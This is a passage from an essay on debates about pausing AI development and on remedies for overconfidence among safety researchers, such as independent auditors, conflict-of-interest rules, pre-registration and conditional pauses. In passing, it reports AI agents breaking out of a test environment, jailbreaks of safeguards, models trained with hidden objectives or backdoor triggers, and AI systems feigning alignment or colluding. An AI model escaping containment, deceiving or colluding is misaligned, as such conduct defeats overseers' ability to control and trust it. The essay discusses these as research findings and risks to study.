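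She also expected a pause to create an overhang of chips. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the rate she cites, it would be 16 times higher after ten years, and developers could use the better chips immediately if governments lifted the pause all at once. During the pause, the least cautious researchers would move abroad or underground.

Events since 2023 support her view that feedback is valuable. If governments had stopped development at GPT-4, nobody would have seen OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment in July 2026, and that breach taught people a good deal about the limits of existing safeguards. But this is an argument about when to pause. If development stopped today, researchers would have far stronger models to study than they had in 2023, and MacAskill himself favours pausing at around human level. Work on some problems on Dai's list, such as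 consciousness, may also depend less on stronger models than testing alignment techniques does.

Belrose would still object to a well-timed pause that every country joined, because she thinks enforcing it would take something like a world government. In the comments under her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if such a pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1% to 2%. With those figures, extra time for alignment research could lower the risk of catastrophe by at most two percentage points, and no curve would make the pause worthwhile. Hubinger's estimates of the risk of AI disaster are many times higher, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement about Belrose's conclusion.

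### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself, argued in 2026 that making AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. He also argued that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but rejects every slowdown, is in effect planning to die if a slowdown proves necessary.

He also considers the harm from waiting. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He puts the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its future at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence completely removed both dangers, delay would be worthwhile if each year of it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He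 thinks the early years of delay would easily exceed that threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 analysis that counts only people alive today, is less willing to wait. He generally favours a delay of a few years at most, even when the initial risk is very high.

Carlsmith's stricter figure of one point a year would justify a pause of about 36 years if applied to Dai's four problems. This calculation overstates the case because it treats failing to solve all four as equivalent to extinction. Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades. He worries about secret research on algorithms and about how rival countries would approve each other's next models. Inspectors would need to see how a model works before judging it safe, and the leading country would expect them to pass its secrets to its competitors. He also fears that enforcement could concentrate power in one country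 or help authoritarian states catch up. He still thinks a few years of restraint are possible and worth serious effort.

His view suits his employer in some ways. He wants alignment research to continue during a slowdown, including research by AI systems, and he thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. But he wants laws that would stop Anthropic from proceeding unless a neutral third party certified that its safety case met clear standards, which is much more than any company has to do now. Readers can use their own figures to check his argument about what would be lost by waiting, so they don't have to trust him.

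### Late to pause or late to prepare

Starting a pause late does not always waste time, because researchers learn more from stronger models. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion of the plan on LessWrong, tentatively suggests that alarming incidents may be happening about often enough to frighten governments into a deal. In that case, a deal might come in time even if experts are too confident today.

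Late preparation is harder to excuse than late agreement. Inspectors, rules for data centres and working relations with China all take time to set up, and they are useful whether a slowdown lasts one year or twenty. Inspection also gets harder with delay. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every eight months, it falls by about 65% a year, and inspectors have to look for much smaller projects. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes". Overconfidence would probably do the most damage here, because people who trust their safety methods have little reason to start preparing.

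## What could a safety field do to keep its confidence in line with its evidence?

Most professions handle experts' stakes by asking experts to disclose them. Disclosure is meant to let decision-makers allow for an expert's stake when they weigh her opinion. It doesn't change the stake itself or how confident the expert is.

### Declaring a stake

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people make the right allowance for an adviser's incentives. Students guessed the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about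 $24 when they did.

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. They earned less than guessers who did not know, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had fair warning. A sincere safety researcher would not exaggerate on purpose, so the harm from disclosure may be smaller in the cases Dai has in mind.

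Disclosing a conflict of interest may also have little benefit. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed some randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal the authors' declared interests. Across about 1,500 manuscripts, these reviewers gave almost the same ratings as those who didn't see the declarations. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted an adviser less after he declared a conflict but felt more pressure to follow his advice, because refusing looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else revealed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An official should therefore learn about an expert's stake from a third party and decide without the expert present.

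Disclosure works better on people who don't yet have a stake. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest mostly avoided having one when they could. Disclosure rules can therefore discourage researchers from acquiring shares, but they can't remove the stake a researcher already has after fifteen years of training in a particular approach.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can at least prompt readers to ask whether it influenced the author's position. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the safety policies that AI companies were beginning to adopt. He opened by saying that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader, whose view of the danger was very close to Karnofsky's, wondered how much the conflict explained his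 preference for those policies over an immediate pause. This was a fair question, but the disclosure didn't give readers a way to answer it.

### Letting experts testify but not vote

Medicine has stricter rules for the panels that write clinical guidelines. In 2011 the American Institute of Medicine recommended that members with conflicts of interest should be a minority of any panel and that its chair should have none. The American College of Chest Physicians went further in its 2012 guidelines on preventing blood clots, treating intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. Gordon Guyatt, who later chaired the red meat panel, helped design the policy. An expert who had written a study bearing directly on a recommendation could help assemble the evidence but was not supposed to decide what to recommend.

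The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, has a similar arrangement. An expert with important knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend its meetings as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists answer questions, but they do not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the final classification. This rule covers campaigners as well as industry. At the 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, the invited specialist worked part-time for an environmental group. The agency also has someone unconnected with a study write or check its summary.

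Rules like these don't make anyone less overconfident. They reduce the influence of overconfident people on the verdict, and a simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose disinterested experts would split evenly on whether a safety method is adequate, while 63% of experts with a stake would approve it, as the relative risk in the medical reviews implied. If eleven panel members vote independently, the chance of a majority for approval is:

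| Members with a stake | Chance that the panel approves |
|---|---|
| 11 of 11 | 82% |
| 5 of 11 | 66% |
| None | 50% |

Limiting people with a stake to a minority of the panel would remove about half of the distortion, and taking away their votes would remove the rest. No trial has tested whether panel rules have this effect, and the evidence that conflicts of interest affect guidelines at all remains uncertain.

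The drawback is a loss of expertise, because in a young field almost everyone who understands a method well may have helped to build it or a competitor to it. IARC's arrangement reduces this problem because the specialists still explain what they know. An alignment panel could draw its voters from computer security, statistics and neighbouring branches of AI research, although they would need time to learn the subject.

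### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

AI companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. They also agreed to have minimum standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a review by independent board members by then.

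An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a stake of her own. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

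Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model.

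The arrangements at AI companies are still closer to the old system in Gujarat. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in AI's success beyond this contract. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying for the evaluation but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

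Anthropic has also given employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to meet this standard. Its six evaluators at Anthropic can publish their findings without the company's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). This gives them more independence than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR, 2026).

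An evaluator can be financially independent of an AI company and still have close ties to its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to decline the work. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also has political critics, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. The two groups of critics would expect opposite biases, one towards the companies and the other towards alarm.

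OpenAI says it has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first round of work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose the assessors well but that their access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

An industry body could take the choice of auditor away from the companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. If such a body assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, it would copy the main features of the Gujarat experiment.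 The companies would still fund it, however, and neither it nor any auditor can apply tests that don't yet exist. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Naming the result that would count as failure

Researchers could state in advance what result would prove them wrong. If Kunda is right that people need a plausible justification to believe what they want to believe, this would leave researchers less room to construct one afterwards. It directly addresses overconfidence and takes almost no effort.

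Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Around then, researchers had to start registering in advance which outcome they would measure, and only 2 of the 25 trials published later found a benefit. In psychology, some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of such studies confirmed their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Other factors may explain part of both differences, since later heart trials had to beat better standard care and psychologists may choose this format for ideas they doubt. But differences this large are hard to explain unless many of the successes in the older trials and ordinary studies depended on choices researchers made after seeing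 the data.

For an alignment method, the statement might say how likely the method is to pass a particular test if it works and if it doesn't. Suppose its inventor is 60% sure that it works, and says beforehand that a working method would pass nine times in ten and a faulty one three times in ten. If it then fails, her confidence should drop to about 18%:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

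She may still find reasons to think the test was unfair, as defenders of vitamin E did, but her colleagues can compare those reasons with what she wrote. This remedy is limited because researchers can often name a decisive test only for today's models. If a method might fail only in systems more capable than their users, researchers may have no safe way to test for that failure.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo proposes a similar practice for difficult career decisions. People would say which beliefs a decision rests on, then admit publicly if one of those beliefs turns out to be false or their reasons change. A researcher might write that she is joining a company because it will not push AI forward faster than its rivals. If it later does, everyone can see that she needs a new reason to stay. Ngo prefers individuals to do this because nobody in particular is responsible for a group's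 statement.

Ngo offers his own standard as an example, which is that research is valuable if it seeks deep scientific understanding and if people of high integrity carry it out. This shows how hard the exercise is, because he and a critic could disagree about whether research meets either condition. Nobody has studied whether such declarations change what people do. People who make them honestly also risk embarrassment that those who declare nothing avoid, so the practice would probably spread only if employers and funders asked for it.

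### Promising in advance to stop

A conditional pause attaches a consequence to a failure condition. Development stops if a model crosses some threshold of danger before adequate safeguards exist. This addresses the last step of Dai's argument, because people agree to hold back before anyone has to give up work already under way.

Karnofsky was among those promoting the idea in 2023. He wrote that the whole world would pause at once if everyone shared his views, and that even decades might not be enough to prepare. But people disagreed too much about the danger to agree on an immediate pause. Someone who thought the danger remote, or who trusted safety research to keep up, could still accept that certain conditions would justify a pause. Under this plan, overconfidence makes agreement easier, since people who are sure a condition will never be met lose nothing by accepting it.

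Problems arise when the condition is nearly met, because the people interpreting the test results then have something to lose. Karnofsky also foresaw that governments might treat the companies' policies as sufficient, and said regulation would be necessary. A company can also drop its own condition, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A better version would specify what happens when test results are unclear and let someone outside the company decide whether the condition has been met.

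Researchers could also pledge together to stop making models more capable for a fixed number of months, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026. The pledge would bind only if enough employees signed at each of the seven leading companies the proposal names, two of them in China. Signatories could take leave or sabbaticals, or keep working but only on safety. A website would verify where they worked and publish a running total of signatures for each company under a code letter, but keep names secret unless the pledge took effect.

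This addresses the problem that one person who stops alone achieves little, which people can't fix just by being honest about their confidence. The totals would also be better evidence of support than the open letter of July 2026, because people who signed could lose their jobs. According to the proposal, foreign researchers in the United States on work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could face worse consequences.

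The pledge would be unlikely to take effect. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching its threshold, all seven would reach theirs about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Leaving out the companies least likely to join would raise the odds, but one reader estimated that those companies were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would have to include them. The pledge also does nothing about overconfidence, since a researcher who trusts her company's safeguards has no reason to sign. The proposal would start with a survey to learn what would make people willing to sign, which would be useful even if no pledge followed.

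### Inviting opponents to test the method

Dai learned to doubt himself in cryptography, a field that rewards people who break other people's ideas. In 2017, the American standards agency NIST accepted 69 entries for the first round of its search for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers, and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. One method, SIKE, survived until the summer of 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone could run the attack, so SIKE's inventors could not argue that it was unfair.

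Even so, the mathematical idea behind SIKE had been public for eleven years before anyone broke the scheme. Feedback in cryptography is fast in the sense that a break is undeniable once someone finds it, but finding one can take years.

Parts of alignment research already work like this. People find prompts that get around a new model's safeguards, often within days of its release. Researchers also plant faults in models. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, did not. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it. These exercises reduce overconfidence in detection and training methods,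 and companies could run many more of them.

But in each case somebody knew the right answer, which isn't true of a fault that arises by itself. A model clever enough to hide such a fault may also differ from any that researchers have built for practice. Dai's other problems are even less like cryptography, because nobody can prove a theory of consciousness wrong in an hour by attacking it.

For questions like that, rivals can run an adversarial collaboration, in which they agree in advance on an experiment and on what each side predicts, often with a neutral team to collect the data. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did this with 256 participants, and *Nature* published the results in 2025. Some important predictions of each theory failed. The work took about seven years and neither camp gave up its theory, but outsiders now have a list of failed predictions that each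 side had accepted as fair.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about extinction from AI and 11 who were not, and had them discuss the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's typical estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 ended at about 20%, and the sceptics' at about 0.1%, hardly closer than when they started. The two groups did learn why they disagreed. But even the answer to the most informative question they found about the next few years would close only about 5% of the gap, so waiting for events to settle the argument may take too long.

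### Funding approaches that fail differently

Funding several approaches can also help keep a field from becoming overconfident as a whole, which can happen through hiring and funding even when no individual is biased. It helps only if the approaches do not share the same weakness.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different alignment techniques fail in the same circumstances. AI companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail together one time in ten, so using ten is no safer than using one.

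Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in ability, a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour, and AI systems colluding with each other.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them by written rules | 6 | 0 |
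| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

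The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit how companies already train models, but all five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only condition that threatens both is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

These are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call them exploratory. Their discussion of iterated amplification also raises deception and collusion, which the count of two leaves out. Still, a partial overlap is enough to make an official far too confident, even if every team reports its own failure rate accurately. Suppose three techniques each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each technique's failures come from a shared cause that defeats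 all three, the figure is about 5%, fifty times higher.

Dung and Mai therefore want funders to favour techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of the leading methods, even if they are less reliable on their own. Two such techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would probably produce less capable systems for the same money, so companies in a race are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai look to publicly funded programmes instead. Funders would also have to support some people whose ideas most of the field considers poor, even though the field is probably right about most of those ideas.

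### Jobs that continue through a pause

The nuclear weapons laboratories found a test ban easier to accept once stockpile stewardship had given them other work. The AI safety field could arrange other work for its researchers before a pause instead of after one. Researchers would then have less to lose from a pause, which would weaken the pressure to be overconfident in their own solutions and to oppose slowing AI.

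During a pause, governments would need people to inspect data centres, study existing models and judge whether the condition for resuming had been met. Funders could promise now to continue grants during a pause, and could move their own money out of AI shares so that a pause would not shrink it. Companies could pay the staff who judge a model's safety in cash. Guaranteeing the salaries of 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, less than the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to put into evaluation.

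Evidence that this would change behaviour comes mostly from Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research, to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. Funders did not award the grants at random, so more cautious scientists may have been more likely to get them.

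Jan Kulveit, who thinks that rewarding jobs distort people's beliefs, would also rather change the incentives than rely on people to make sacrifices. But guaranteed jobs would create a new stake, because people employed to check compliance with a pause would have a reason to think it should continue. A salary also wouldn't replace the identity that people get from their work, so someone who has spent ten years trying to solve alignment may not want a job counting AI chips.

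### Telling newcomers early

Dai proposes the simplest remedy, which is to warn people early that the problems may not be solvable in time. A newcomer who hears this before she has a job or reputation in the field can build her identity around reducing the danger by any means, rather than around one kind of solution. If the work goes badly, calling for a pause would then be part of her job rather than an admission that she had wasted her career.

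Telling recruits that a field's central problem may be hopeless could drive them away from problems that, as MacAskill says, hardly anyone is working on. Research on recruitment suggests that this risk is easy to overstate. Some employers give applicants a "realistic job preview", which describes the unpleasant parts of the work as well as the attractive ones. Jean Phillips combined 40 studies of such previews in 1998 and found that people who received one were, if anything, slightly less likely to drop out of the application process and slightly less likely to leave the job later. The effects were small, and they may not apply here, because a drawback such as night shifts is very different from the possibility that the work can't succeed.

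Which people the warning puts off matters as much as how many. If it mainly puts off those who find it convincing, the field will be left mostly with people who don't, and it will be more overconfident than if nobody had given the warning. Recruiters could guard against this by giving pessimists work where pessimism is useful, such as looking for flaws in other people's solutions or designing the inspections that a pause would need.
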